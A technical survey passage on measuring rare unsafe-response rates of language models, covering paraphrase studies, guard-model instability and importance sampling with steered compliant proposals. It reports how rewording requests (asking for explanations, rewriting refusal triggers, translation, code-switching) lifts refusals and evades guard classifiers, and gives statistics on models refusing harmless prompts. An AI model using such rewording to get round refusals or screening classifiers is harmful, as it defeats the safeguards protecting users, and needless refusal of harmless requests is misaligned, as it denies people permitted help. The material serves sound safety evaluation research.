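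Changing what a request asks for can also remove refusals. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, took 265 cases in which a model sometimes refused to provide something usable, such as instructions or code, and rewrote them to ask for an explanation of the same topic. The models then answered 263 of the rewritten requests in all four tries. The requests came from harmless and controversial sets, not the harmful one, so the result is weak evidence about dangerous requests.

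Many rewrites fall between these cases. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), GPT-4o rewrites the parts of harmful prompts that trigger refusals, using three levels of change. The lightest mostly swaps words, the middle one drops some constraints, and the heaviest keeps only the general intent and leaves out several of the things and events in the original. There is no obvious point at which the request becomes a different one. Small changes can also add up, so a procedure that repeatedly rewrites its own output needs to compare each version with the original, not just the previous version.

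Testers who need thousands of wordings have to automate the rule. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, used sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. They kept a rewrite if its embedding had a cosine similarity of at least 0.60 with the original's (the maximum is 1). This rule is loose, because two requests on the same topic can score that high even if they are for different things. Anonto and colleagues classed 436 of their roughly 10,000 prompts as similar to the original on the surface but different in meaning.

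A few bad rewrites in a hundred do little damage to an ordinary benchmark, but they can ruin an estimate of a very low rate. Suppose faithful rewrites of a request get a response labelled unsafe at an average rate of $10^{-6}$, but 1% of all the rewrites change it into an easier request that gets such a response 1% of the time. These bad rewrites add $0.01 \times 0.01 = 10^{-4}$ to the measured average, a hundred times as much as all the faithful ones. Checking a random sample of rewrites won't prevent this. The tester needs to check the wordings that produced the failures, which are usually few enough to read.

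### Where the wordings come from

The four main sources of wordings have different weaknesses.

| Source | Coverage | Repeatability | Probability of a given wording | Refusals by the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model rewriter | Wide, but in the rewriter's own style | Good with saved weights, poor with a hosted model that changes | Computable for separate draws, given access to token probabilities | Some requests, often the most dangerous |
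| Back-translation | A few texts per request | Good until the provider updates its system | Not usually available | None |
| Code-switching program | Only mixed-language text | Exact if the program and its dictionary stay fixed | Computable if the program makes random choices by a known rule | None |
| Logged user queries | What people really write, but few examples of any one harmful request | A saved log is repeatable, a new one will differ | Only observed frequencies | None |

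Back-translation means translating a text into another language and back again. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* tries up to seven intermediate languages and keeps the first result that is neither too close to the original nor too far from it. This gives one new wording per request, which is enough to test whether wording matters but too few to find a failure that only one wording in 10,000 produces. The same study also uses code-switching, which replaces the noun phrases of an English sentence with Chinese ones. A program that switched each of $k$ phrases with probability one half would produce $2^k$ possible texts with known probabilities, though few real users would write most of them.

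The probability column matters because some of the faster estimators, such as importance sampling over wordings, need it. A language-model rewriter's token probabilities supply it if the tester draws each text separately. Angell and colleagues instead asked for all 25 rewrites in a single list. Each item depends on the items before it, so the probability that a given wording appears is a sum over every list that could contain it, which nobody can compute. The 25 texts also aren't independent draws, because a model writing a list tends to avoid repeating itself. This widens the coverage but breaks the independence assumption behind most of the formulas for $n$ draws from $D$.

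The models used to reword requests are themselves safety-trained, and they refuse some requests. Angell and colleagues picked Grok-3 because it refused less often than comparable models, but it still rejected four of their 313 requests, all on biosecurity. Meguimtsop and Acuna used Claude Fable 5.1, which refused 40 of 200 rewriting tasks, and only 116 of the remaining 160 rewrites passed their checks. The requests that a rewriter refuses are likely to be among the most dangerous, and an estimate based on the rest doesn't cover them. A rewriter can also soften a request without refusing it, which is harder to notice.

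Logged queries avoid this problem, and they are the only source that shows how people really phrase things. But few outsiders have access to them, and someone still has to decide which queries express the same request. Angell and colleagues say that a model of real users' prompts would be an extremely valuable next step. Their experiment uses Grok-3's distribution over wordings, so its results describe how rates vary across the wordings Grok-3 tends to write.

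### Twenty-five rewrites of each request

Angell and colleagues asked Grok-3 only for paraphrases, not for anything adversarial. They estimated $e(x)$ for every wording of the 309 requests that Grok-3 accepted, using importance sampling with a less safe version of the target model as the substitute.

Rewording a request often changed the rate by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading hostility to foreigners, the estimate for Phi-4 was $9.3 \times 10^{-7}$ with the original wording and 0.19 with the worst of the 25 rewrites. For Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from $1.3 \times 10^{-7}$ to 0.28, though a different rewrite was the worst. For Qwen2.5-7B, it rose from $2.0 \times 10^{-4}$ to 0.45.

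The high ends of these ranges are much easier to trust than the low ends. A wording with a rate of 0.19 should produce about 19 unsafe responses in 100 ordinary tries, which anyone with the model can check. Checking a rate of $9.3 \times 10^{-7}$ the same way would take millions of responses, and one published estimate is $5.0 \times 10^{-12}$. These low estimates can be far too small if the substitute model rarely produces the kind of unsafe response that the target gives. The conclusion that a rewrite can turn a rare failure into a common one is therefore safer than any specific ratio between the two rates.

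To check the high estimates, Angell and colleagues took 100 of the requests. For each, they drew 100 ordinary responses to the original wording and 100 to the rewrite with the highest estimated rate. The table gives the share of requests with at least one unsafe response.

| Target model | Original wording | Worst rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

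A wording with a rate of 0.7% has an even chance of failing at least once in 100 responses. So for more than half of the requests, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B probably had a rewrite with a rate of about 0.7% or more. These are large effects for ordinary paraphrases, and testing only the original wordings would have missed most of them.

The main doubt is whether the rewrites still make the same request. Angell and colleagues describe them as generally equivalent in meaning, but they report no systematic check, and some of their published examples lose part of the original. One original asks two questions and its rewrite asks only one. Another asks about assaulting a neighbor, while its rewrite mentions only a physical confrontation. Picking the rewrite with the highest rate makes this worse, because a milder request is more likely to get an answer and so to be picked. A reader would have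 to check the selected rewrites to know how much of the increase comes from changes in meaning.

### Taking the worst of 25 noisy estimates

The highest of the 25 estimated rates is usually too high because the estimates are noisy. Suppose all 25 wordings have a true rate of $10^{-3}$ and the tester draws 500 ordinary responses to each. In nine tests out of ten, at least one wording will fail twice or more, giving an estimated rate of at least 0.004, four times the true rate. Importance sampling can make this worse, since a single response with an unusually large weight can dominate an estimate.

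The remedy is to choose the wording with one set of responses and measure its rate with another. Random variation that made the wording look bad in the first set would recur in the second only by chance. The check with 100 fresh responses does this, and it rules out noise in the original estimates as the explanation for the rise from 11% to 61%.

Fresh responses don't make the comparison fair, however. If the original were another draw from the same distribution as the 25 rewrites, the worst rewrite would have a higher rate of unsafe responses than the original 25 times in 26, even with perfect measurements. The table shows how bad a wording one can find by searching through 25, but not that rewording makes unsafe responses more likely on average. To test that, one would compare the original with a randomly chosen rewrite or with the mean of all 25.

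Other studies handle selection differently. Jordan had chosen prompts that a model sometimes refused, some of which would have been answered on a second attempt without rewriting. From the original refusal records, Jordan calculated that about 29 of the 265 rewritten prompts would be answered in all four tries if the rewriting had no effect. In fact 263 were, far more than selection could explain. Klerings and colleagues, who report the worst of several grammatical forms, resampled their prompts 10,000 times and picked the worst form anew each time, so their intervals include the uncertainty about which form is worst. Resampling doesn't remove the upward bias from picking the worst form, but that bias is unlikely to account for gaps of 15 to 71 points.

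### Five forms of 370 requests

*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* is more controlled, sending every model the same five fixed versions of each request: the original, a back-translated paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect framing. Each model responds once to each version at temperature 0. The next table shows the percentage of the 370 requests that drew an unsafe response in each form. The average weights the five forms equally, and the last column counts requests that were safe in the original form but unsafe in at least one other.

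| Target model | Original | Average of five forms | Highest single form | Newly unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6 | 8.8 | 13.5 | 9.2 |
| GPT-4o | 5.4 | 5.8 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1 | 13.9 | 15.1 | 5.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9 | 10.2 | 14.9 | 13.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9 | 15.7 | 20.0 | 6.2 |

No form was the worst for every model. The Chinese translation nearly doubled GPT-4o-mini's unsafe rate and roughly halved Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Of 20 comparisons between a rewrite and the original, six were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and most of those showed fewer unsafe responses with the rewrite. The tests had little power because only about 26 requests changed label in a typical comparison, so they could have missed smaller effects.

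The title's claim that single prompts underestimate the risk is true for the share of requests that fail in at least one form, but not for the average. For three of the five models, the original wording gave a higher unsafe rate than the equal-weight average of all five forms. The equal weights are arbitrary, and according to the study, the forms are not a sample from any defined population. The study therefore measures sensitivity to wording and doesn't estimate $\mu$ for any $D$.

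Some label changes could have come from chance rather than wording. To measure this, the study repeated the original form of each request five times at temperature 0 for GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3. The response text often changed (98% of DeepSeek-V3's repeats differed), but the safety label didn't change for any of the 370 requests. This result is compatible with a true rate of chance label changes of up to 1%, which is well below the 9.2% and 6.2% of newly unsafe requests for these two models. The study didn't run this check on the other three models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the largest effect. Larsen and *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* both report label changes between runs at temperature 0, so we can't assume the rate is zero for every model.

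Changes in meaning don't explain much of the effect either. After removing the rewrites that the judge model flagged as changing the intent, the share of requests with an unsafe response to at least one wording fell from 27.8% to 25.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and stayed the same for GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3. But the same judge model also labelled the responses, so its systematic errors could affect both steps.

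A more serious limit is that three of the four rewrites depend on the same machine-translation tools, so their errors and stylistic quirks are likely to be similar, as are the models' reactions to them. If the five forms had failed independently, 26% to 58% of requests would have had an unsafe response in at least one form, depending on the model. The actual range was 12% to 28%. The indirect framing came from a language model, and on its own it made 1.1% to 4.6% of requests newly unsafe in the three models for which the study gives a figure. Four rewriting methods that were more independent of each other might well have found more failures.

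### Why the two experiments differ in size

Wording changed the rates by factors of thousands in one experiment and changed the label of 5 to 13% of requests in the other. Much of this gap comes from what each experiment could detect. If a request's original wording has a rate of $10^{-7}$ and its worst rewrite has a rate of 0.02, the rewrite has an 87% chance of failing at least once in the 100 responses used in the check by Angell and colleagues. With one response at temperature 0, both wordings would most likely get a refusal, and the request would count as stable. Importance sampling can detect even a change from one very small rate to another.

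The number of rewrites also matters, because the worst of 25 will tend to be worse than the worst of four, particularly when the four share their tools. The targets were small open models in one case and mostly large commercial ones in the other, and the requests and judges also differed. No experiment has separated these causes. Running Grok-3's 25 rewrites at temperature 0 on the same models would show how much of the gap comes from decoding.

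The repeated-sampling experiment is more informative about rare failures because it measures $e(x)$ itself. The five-form study gives better evidence that differences in the failure rate come from wording rather than chance or a change of intent. However, the requests in that study fail fairly often, and its results would not show the effect of a rewording that raises the rate from $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-4}$.

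### Safety classifiers and refusals of harmless requests

Wording also affects guard models, which are classifiers that screen a chatbot's inputs or outputs. Testers often use them as judges. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, tested six open guard models on paraphrases of the chatbot's response, not the user's request. Their results therefore concern the judge's reliability and don't directly measure how a target model reacts to different wordings. In one example, two ways of declining to answer received safety scores of 0.98 and 0.41, so the second was classified as unsafe.

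Errors were much more common for responses that a guard had confidently scored as unsafe. Between 36% and 75% of these had at least one paraphrase that the guard labelled safe, while only 0.06% to 0.8% of responses confidently scored as safe had one that it labelled unsafe. Several of the higher percentages are round numbers such as 50, 60 and 75, which suggests that few responses were confidently scored as unsafe. The same small language model both wrote the paraphrases and checked their meaning. Still, if a new wording of a request leads the target model to phrase an unsafe answer differently, the guard may miss it, which would make the measured rate for that wording too low.

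Models also refuse some wordings of a harmless request and accept others. In the experiment by Anonto and colleagues, models refused between 1.9% (Qwen 2.5 7B) and 62.2% (Llama 2 13B) of harmless prompts. Their main score for inconsistency compares each refused prompt with the five most similar accepted ones. It adds up differences in the tokens and their probabilities, so it can rise only because the texts differ more. A count of requests that a model refuses in one wording and accepts in another would be easier to interpret.

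Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, took harmless prompts that a model refused and replaced one influential word with a synonym that had no harmful associations. The refusal rate fell by 3 to 28 percentage points across eight models. Some fall was possible by chance because they had selected prompts that the model refused, but replacing an unimportant word in the same way changed the rate by no more than two points. They used a procedure designed to find influential words, so replacing a word chosen at random would usually have less effect.

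The five-form study found the same instability in 250 harmless prompts. Each model answered the original but refused at least one rewrite for between 6% and 18% of them. For Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, these new refusals were more common than new unsafe responses, although the harmless and harmful prompts covered different topics. Klerings and colleagues found that the grammatical forms in which Gemma-2 2B most reliably refused harmful requests were also those in which it most often refused harmless ones. A rewriter that favors such forms would make a model look safer than it is for people who write in other ways.

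## Importance sampling over the responses to one wording

Nearly all samples from plain Monte Carlo are refusals. Importance sampling avoids this by drawing from a different distribution, called the proposal, and weighting the samples to correct for the difference. Here the wording $x$ is fixed, and the tester wants to estimate its per-wording rate, $e(x)$.

### The identity and its condition

Let $p(y)$ be the probability that the target model gives the response $y$ to this wording, and let $h(y)$ be 1 if the judge labels $y$ unsafe and 0 otherwise. The rate is a sum over all possible responses. If $q(y)$ is the probability of the same response under the proposal, then multiplying and dividing each term by $q(y)$ leaves the sum unchanged:

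$$e(x) = \sum_y p(y)\,h(y) = \sum_y q(y)\,\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\,h(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\bigl[w(y)\,h(y)\bigr], \qquad w(y) = \frac{p(y)}{q(y)} .$$

The last expression is an average over responses drawn from the proposal. The tester therefore draws $k$ responses from $q$, has the judge label them, and computes

$$\hat e = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} w(y_i)\,h(y_i).$$

Every term has mean $e(x)$, so the estimate is unbiased for any $k$. The importance weight $w(y)$ is the product of the ratios of target probability to proposal probability for each token in the response. Both probabilities must use the temperature and other sampling settings that define the rate.

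The identity holds only if $q(y) > 0$ for every unsafe response that the target can give, which is called the support condition. If the proposal can never produce some of those responses, the estimate is too low on average by their total probability under the target. Language models usually meet the condition because the step that turns token scores into probabilities never gives exactly zero, unless the software discards unlikely tokens before sampling. The practical problem is responses whose probability under the proposal is positive but far too small.

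A good proposal greatly reduces the number of draws needed. Suppose that $e(x) = 10^{-5}$ and that the proposal makes every unsafe response 50,000 times as likely, so that half its responses are unsafe. Each unsafe response then has a weight of $2 \times 10^{-5}$, and 100 draws give a relative error of 10%. Plain Monte Carlo would need ten million draws for the same relative error. The ideal proposal would produce only unsafe responses, each with probability $p(y)/e(x)$. All the weights would then equal $e(x)$, so a single draw would give the exact answer, but writing down this proposal requires already knowing $e(x)$.

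Owen (2018) writes in *Monte Carlo* that importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy but can also give infinite variance. A proposal can fail without any visible sign, as the next example shows.

### A proposal that neglects one kind of failure

Suppose the target has two kinds of unsafe response to a wording. Sometimes it answers directly, and sometimes it begins with a refusal and then answers anyway. The tester uses a more compliant model as the proposal. That model often answers directly but hardly ever starts with a refusal, so it produces refusals followed by answers even less often than the target does.

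| Unsafe response | Probability under the target | Probability under the proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | $4 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.4 | $10^{-5}$ |
| Refusal, then an answer | $6 \times 10^{-6}$ | $10^{-6}$ | 6 |

The true rate is $10^{-5}$. If each run has 1,000 draws, the second kind never appears in 999 out of 1,000 runs. In those runs, the tester sees about 400 direct answers and reports a rate of about $4 \times 10^{-6}$, with a 95% interval from $3.7 \times 10^{-6}$ to $4.3 \times 10^{-6}$. The estimate is 60% too low, and the interval excludes the true rate. In the remaining run, one response of the second kind adds $6/1{,}000$ to the estimate, making it about 600 times the true rate. The average over all runs is exactly $10^{-5}$ because the estimator is unbiased.

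With plain Monte Carlo, a tester would need about 500,000 responses to have a 95% chance of seeing the second kind at least once, compared with three million from the proposal. The proposal also has higher variance. With 1,000 draws, its relative error is about 1,900%, against 1,000% for plain Monte Carlo.

Testers often monitor importance sampling with the effective sample size,

$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{\bigl(\sum_i w_i\bigr)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

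which, as *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) explains, runs from 1, when one weight dominates, to the number of samples, when all the weights are equal. Applied to the unsafe responses of a typical run in the example, it gives 400 out of 400, a perfect score. In the rare run that includes the second kind, it falls to about 1. The diagnostic thus raises the alarm only when the tester has found the missing kind of failure, and looks healthiest when the estimate is wrong. The variance computed from the sampled weights has the same defect, and Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, call it inherently unreliable as a test of convergence.

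### A more compliant version of the target

Angell and colleagues build their proposal distribution by shifting the target model's internal activations while it writes, which makes it more likely to comply. Making the shift stronger produces more unsafe responses but also moves the proposal further from the original model, so the importance weights vary more.

They use two methods to keep the proposal close to the target. The first is to draw each token from a mixture of the two models' distributions, with a share $\alpha$ for the target. The proposal's probability for each token is then at least $\alpha$ times the target's, which guarantees the support condition. However, this only loosely bounds the weight of a whole response, because the ratio of the target's probability to the proposal's can reach $1/\alpha$ at every token. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the weight of a 20-token response can be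 as high as $2^{20}$, or about a million.

A tester could instead mix whole responses, drawing each one entirely from the target with probability $\alpha$ and entirely from the compliant model otherwise. No weight could then exceed $1/\alpha$, however long the response. This cap limits how much a neglected kind of failure can distort the estimate, but it doesn't ensure that the tester samples that kind. In the example above, drawing a tenth of the responses from the target would lower the weight of the second kind of failure from 6 to 4, and 1,000 draws would still almost certainly miss it.

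The second device is switching, in which the compliant model writes the first few tokens and the target writes the rest. After the switch, the two probabilities in the weight are identical and cancel, so only the opening tokens affect the weight. This works well if a compliant opening is enough to make the target answer the request. If the target tends to refuse a few sentences later, the proposal will still produce few unsafe responses.

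That leaves three settings to choose: the strength of the shift, the mixing share and the switching point. Angell and colleagues choose them with the cross-entropy method, a standard technique for tuning proposals. It looks for the proposal $q_\phi$ closest to the ideal one, $p^*(y) = p(y)h(y)/e(x)$, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,q_\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p^*}\!\left[\log\frac{p^*(y)}{q_\phi(y)}\right] = \text{constant} - \frac{1}{e(x)}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\bigl[h(y)\log q_\phi(y)\bigr].$$

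The constant and the factor $1/e(x)$ don't depend on the settings $\phi$, so the tester can ignore both. The remaining expectation depends on rare unsafe responses, and importance sampling can estimate it too. Angell and colleagues draw responses from many randomly chosen settings, weight the unsafe ones, and pick the settings that give those responses the highest weighted log-probability. They can assess each candidate setting without drawing new responses, because the model can compute the probability of an existing response in one pass.

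A theorem by Chatterjee and Diaconis supports this choice of objective. For a rare event, importance sampling needs roughly $\exp\bigl(\mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,q)\bigr)$ samples if the log-weights of the event's outcomes cluster around their mean. With far fewer samples, the estimate is very likely to be too low. Minimizing the divergence therefore minimizes the exponent of the sample size. The theorem's condition fails in the example above because the two kinds of response have very different weights. The formula gives about 3,000 samples there, far too few to find the second kind.

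Another limitation is that the search uses only unsafe responses that at least one of the random settings produced, so a kind of failure that none of them produced does not affect the choice.

### Tests on five models

Angell and colleagues chose the settings using 10% of the 313 StrongREJECT requests, then kept a single proposal for each target model. For every request, they compared an estimate from 1,000 proposal responses with a reference rate, the fraction of unsafe responses among 10,000 ordinary ones. Most estimates were close to the reference for all five models. Across their experiments, they report matching the reference with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain Monte Carlo. Estimating rates near $10^{-4}$ took about 500 proposal responses, whereas 500 ordinary responses would contain an unsafe one only about 5% of the time.

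The proposal also found more of the requests that can fail: with 500 responses per request, it gave more requests an estimate above zero than ordinary sampling did with 1,000. In a further test with 500 responses per estimate, the chosen settings had a lower mean squared error than the other strengths of shift tested, for every model.

These comparisons leave out requests for which all 10,000 ordinary responses were safe, because a reference estimate of zero can't confirm any particular small rate. The evidence therefore covers rates down to about $10^{-4}$, where the reference is already noisy. Below that, the estimates depend on the proposal producing all the important kinds of failure, which the experiment can't check.

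The same method can estimate other kinds of unwanted response to harmless questions. Angell and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (inventing facts), with 20 leading questions for each trait. One question was about the mating habits of the Pacific tree octopus, which doesn't exist. A larger model scored each response from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and a response counted as showing the trait if both scores were at least 50. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain Monte Carlo at every sample size. It helped more with sycophancy, which was much rarer than hallucination in both models. The test was small, with only 40 questions and two models, but it suggests the approach isn't limited to refusals.

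### A less favorable test

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, compared the method with their own. They gave it a budget of 1,024 samples, repeated each estimate five times, and calculated reference values from 10,000 ordinary responses. The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B on StrongREJECT requests from three categories.

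| Category | Reference rate | Mean estimate | Unsafe share of proposal responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 1.79% | 2.34% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 2.13% | 1.88% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.57% | 0.39% |

The estimates are off by 31%, 44% and 129%. At the first two rates, 1,024 ordinary responses would give a relative error of about 19% and 16% in a single run, so plain Monte Carlo would have done better. The last column shows that the proposal produced unsafe responses about as often as the target or less often, which may explain the errors. A useful proposal should produce them far more often. This one was evidently badly tuned, perhaps because the budget was too small for the search. The result is weak evidence about how a well-tuned proposal would perform at a rate of $10^{-5}$, but it shows that the method can fail even at rates high enough that it isn't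 needed.

A second experiment by Liu and colleagues tests coverage more directly. They estimated how often a 33-million-parameter story-writing model produces a story that a classifier scores as toxic. At the threshold used for tuning, the estimate was $4.5 \times 10^{-5}$, within 3% of the reference. They then lowered the threshold, so that milder stories also counted, and reused the same samples. The estimate rose to $1.2 \times 10^{-4}$, which was 58% below the new reference of $2.9 \times 10^{-4}$. The proposal had been tuned to produce stories that met the original definition, and it rarely produced the milder ones. A tester who switches to a stricter judge, which flags more responses, will have the same problem and should tune the proposal again.

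### Training the proposal's weights

The activation method needs examples of the behavior to construct the shift, and some unsafe responses to tune it. At a rate of $10^{-8}$, there may be no such responses. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by training a copy of the target to produce the event, using a signal that doesn't require the event to have occurred.

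They start from a formula for the variance of the estimate. Let $r$ be the probability of an unsafe response under the proposal. Let $p^*$ be the target's distribution restricted to unsafe responses, as before, and $q^*$ the proposal's. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat e) = \frac{e(x)^2}{k}\left[\frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{\chi^2(p^*\,\|\,q^*)}{r}\right], \qquad \chi^2(p^*\,\|\,q^*) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q^*}\!\left[\left(\frac{p^*(y)}{q^*(y)} - 1\right)^{\!2}\right].$$

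The first term measures how rare unsafe responses are under the proposal. The second measures how much the weights vary, and it is zero when the proposal makes every unsafe response more likely by the same factor. For plain Monte Carlo, $r = e(x)$ and the second term is zero, so the squared relative error is again $(1-e(x))/(k\,e(x))$. In the example with two kinds of response, the first term is only 1.5, while the second is about 360,000. Making the proposal even more compliant would reduce the first term and probably increase the second.

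Both terms are hard to reduce directly. When nearly every sample is safe, the judge's labels are nearly all zero and can't guide the training. Yang and colleagues therefore train on a surrogate, a score that varies smoothly with the model's weights and tends to rise as the event becomes more likely. For example, if the event is the appearance of a certain word in the text, the surrogate is the log-probability of that word, averaged over all positions. This average is informative even in texts that don't contain the word.

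At each of 300 steps, the procedure draws 128 responses from the current proposal and adjusts the weights to raise the surrogate minus a penalty. The penalty is the KL divergence from the proposal to the target, computed from the full set of next-token probabilities at each position. It discourages the proposal from concentrating on a few easy ways of producing the event. A controller strengthens the penalty when the effective sample size falls too low and relaxes it otherwise. After training, the tester freezes the proposal and draws fresh responses for the estimate. The estimate counts only real occurrences of the event, so a poor surrogate doesn't bias it but can make its variance very large.

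The dispersion term is hard to penalize directly because its largest contributions come from unsafe responses that the proposal rarely produces, so most batches contain none of them. Yang and colleagues found that a direct penalty of this kind left the weights spread over many more orders of magnitude. They also state that the effective sample size can't be used to certify coverage, and they use it only to adjust the penalty.

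The surrogate has to score every important kind of failure highly, because nothing else in the procedure will recover a kind it misses. It can also score some safe responses highly, since these only waste samples.

### Results on events that can be checked

Yang and colleagues tested the method on 319 events, using GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (2.6 billion). In 246 of them, a given token appears in the next 10, 30 or 50 tokens after a fixed prompt. For example, GPT-2 writes "Sorceress" within 50 tokens of "Once upon a time" with a probability of about $6 \times 10^{-5}$. The rarest have probabilities near $10^{-9}$. Another ten events require three tokens to appear, and the remaining 63 require a text's profanity score to exceed a threshold.

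They chose these events because the true probabilities are known. For a single token, the model computes its probability at every step, so each ordinary sample helps to estimate the rate even if the token never appears. A million samples gave reference values accurate to within about 1%. This method can't be used when a judge has to assess the whole response.

Relative mean squared error can make a useless estimator look better than plain Monte Carlo. At a rate of $10^{-5}$, an estimator that always returns zero has a relative mean squared error of exactly 1, while plain Monte Carlo with 1,000 samples has one of 100. Yang and colleagues instead measure how many samples each method needs to come within a factor of ten of the true rate in 95% of runs, and they count an estimate of zero as a failure. The table shows these sample counts for GPT-2 with ten generated tokens. The first row is an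 average over ten events, and the last column includes training.

| Event | Rate | Ordinary samples | Proposal samples | Saving in computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ | 87 million | 349 | 1,750-fold |
| "the", "was", "connect" in order | $1.3 \times 10^{-6}$ | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35-fold |
| The same three in any order | $3.7 \times 10^{-6}$ | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11-fold |
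| "the", "was", "and" in order | $2.6 \times 10^{-3}$ | 1,156 | 96 | None (59 times slower) |

For single tokens with rates between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-7}$, the average saving was more than 800-fold at all three lengths and at every plotted level of accuracy. The savings for three tokens were smaller, partly because their rates are higher, so plain Monte Carlo needs fewer samples while the amount of training stays the same. But the event that allows any order needed more proposal samples than the one with a fixed order, although it was three times as common, because the proposal has to cover more ways it can happen.

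These are large gains at rates far below any that Angell and colleagues could check. But none of the events depends on a judgment that the response is harmful. Even the profanity score only adds up a fixed number for each token. GPT-2 has no refusal training, and the prompt for Gemma-2 asked for a story. Applying the method to unsafe responses would require a surrogate that rises for every way of helping with a harmful request. A surrogate based on a typical helpful opening would favor direct answers over those that begin with a refusal, as in the example. In a preliminary test of mismatched surrogates, Yang and colleagues trained a proposal for one token and used it for events that also allowed or required other tokens. The error grew as the event differed more from what the surrogate rewarded.

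They didn't compare their method with the one from Angell and colleagues, which needs examples of the event. They tested a version of their training that only shifts activations. On texts of 50 tokens, its advantage shrank faster than that of full training as they required more accuracy. This suggests that a single shift can't make all the ways of producing an event more likely by similar factors.

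### Long responses and limited access

Because the weight is a product over tokens, small differences between the two models compound. If the proposal gives each token of an unsafe response 5% less probability than the target does, the response's weight is about 170 after 100 tokens and more than $10^{11}$ after 500. *Importance Sampling* (2015) shows that the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the KL divergence between the two distributions, which adds up over tokens.

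The texts in the trained-proposal experiments had at most 50 tokens, while a useful answer to a harmful request may run to several hundred. Length did little harm within that range, as the proposal needed 349 samples at 10 tokens, 255 at 30 and 1,103 at 50. Switching back to the target early avoids the problem of length for the rest of the response, if an opening of a few tokens is enough to make unsafe responses common.

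Angell and colleagues show how to extend their estimator to models that reason before answering, but these models are harder to handle because the weight must include every token of the reasoning, even if the judge reads only the answer. In a conversation, the weight is the product of the weights for each of the model's turns. Angell and colleagues did not test the estimator in either case.

Both methods also need more access than outsiders usually have to commercial models. The tester must be able to change the target's activations or weights, and must know the probability it gives each token of a response written by another model. A service that returns only text provides neither. Angell and colleagues suggest that future proposals might need only token probabilities and the ability to write the start of the target's response. A separate compliant model could also act as the proposal if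 the service would score its responses, but its style would probably differ more from the target's, and the importance weights would vary more. For now, these estimates are practical for developers and people who study open-weight models.

### The cost for thousands of wordings

Extending the activation method to many wordings takes fairly little compute, because the same proposal is used for all of them. Angell and colleagues used 500 responses for each of their 7,725 reworded queries, or about 3.9 million per target model. Drawing 10,000 ordinary responses for each query would have taken 77 million. With 10,000 wordings and 1,000 responses each, the target and the judge must both process ten million responses.

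However, a shared proposal may suit some wordings better than others, so differences between their estimated rates partly reflect how well it fits each one.

Yang and colleagues train a new proposal for each event and prompt, which takes 38,400 responses before estimation begins. With Gemma-2, training took 45 minutes on one A100 processor for texts of only ten tokens. At 45 minutes each, 10,000 wordings would need about 7,500 processor-hours, or ten months on a single processor. To estimate a rate $p$ within a factor of ten, plain Monte Carlo needs about $3/p$ samples, so on these timings it uses less processor time than importance sampling for any wording with $p$ above roughly $5 \times 10^{-5}$. Training one proposal on many wordings would spread the training time across them, but Yang and colleagues didn't try it.

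A tester who wants only the average rate doesn't need an accurate estimate for each wording. They can draw a wording from $D$, draw one response to it from the proposal, and average the weighted labels over many such pairs. But a better proposal for the responses reduces only the variance within wordings, not the variance between them. In the earlier example of 10,000 wordings, where a single wording accounts for 95% of the average rate, a million ordinary responses gave a relative error of 22%. With a perfect proposal for every wording, a million responses would still give an error of 9.5%, the same as about five million ordinary responses, because the number of times the worst wording is drawn varies by chance.

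## Estimating over wordings by input search and by activations

When a few wordings account for most of the risk, a tester also needs an efficient way to find them. Wu and Hilton studied a simplified form of this problem, which they call low probability estimation. They used random strings of tokens instead of paraphrases, and single output tokens instead of unsafe responses. Some of their methods could be adapted to paraphrases.

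### A random input and a fixed output

Let $D$ be a distribution over inputs, and let $M(x)$ be the token that the model ranks first after reading the input $x$. For a chosen target token $t$, the quantity to estimate is

$$\Pr_{x\sim D}[M(x) = t].$$

Decoding is greedy, so $M(x) = t$ whenever the target's score, called its logit and written $M_t(x)$, is the highest.

Wu and Hilton used eight distributions over inputs of 21 to 34 tokens. One draws hexadecimal characters, another draws English words by frequency, ignoring grammar, and a third fills the gaps in a fixed prompt with random words. In all eight, the token at each position is independent of the others, so the probability of an input is the product of its token probabilities, $p(x) = p_1(x_1)\cdots p_k(x_k)$.

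### Re-weighting tokens by their gradients

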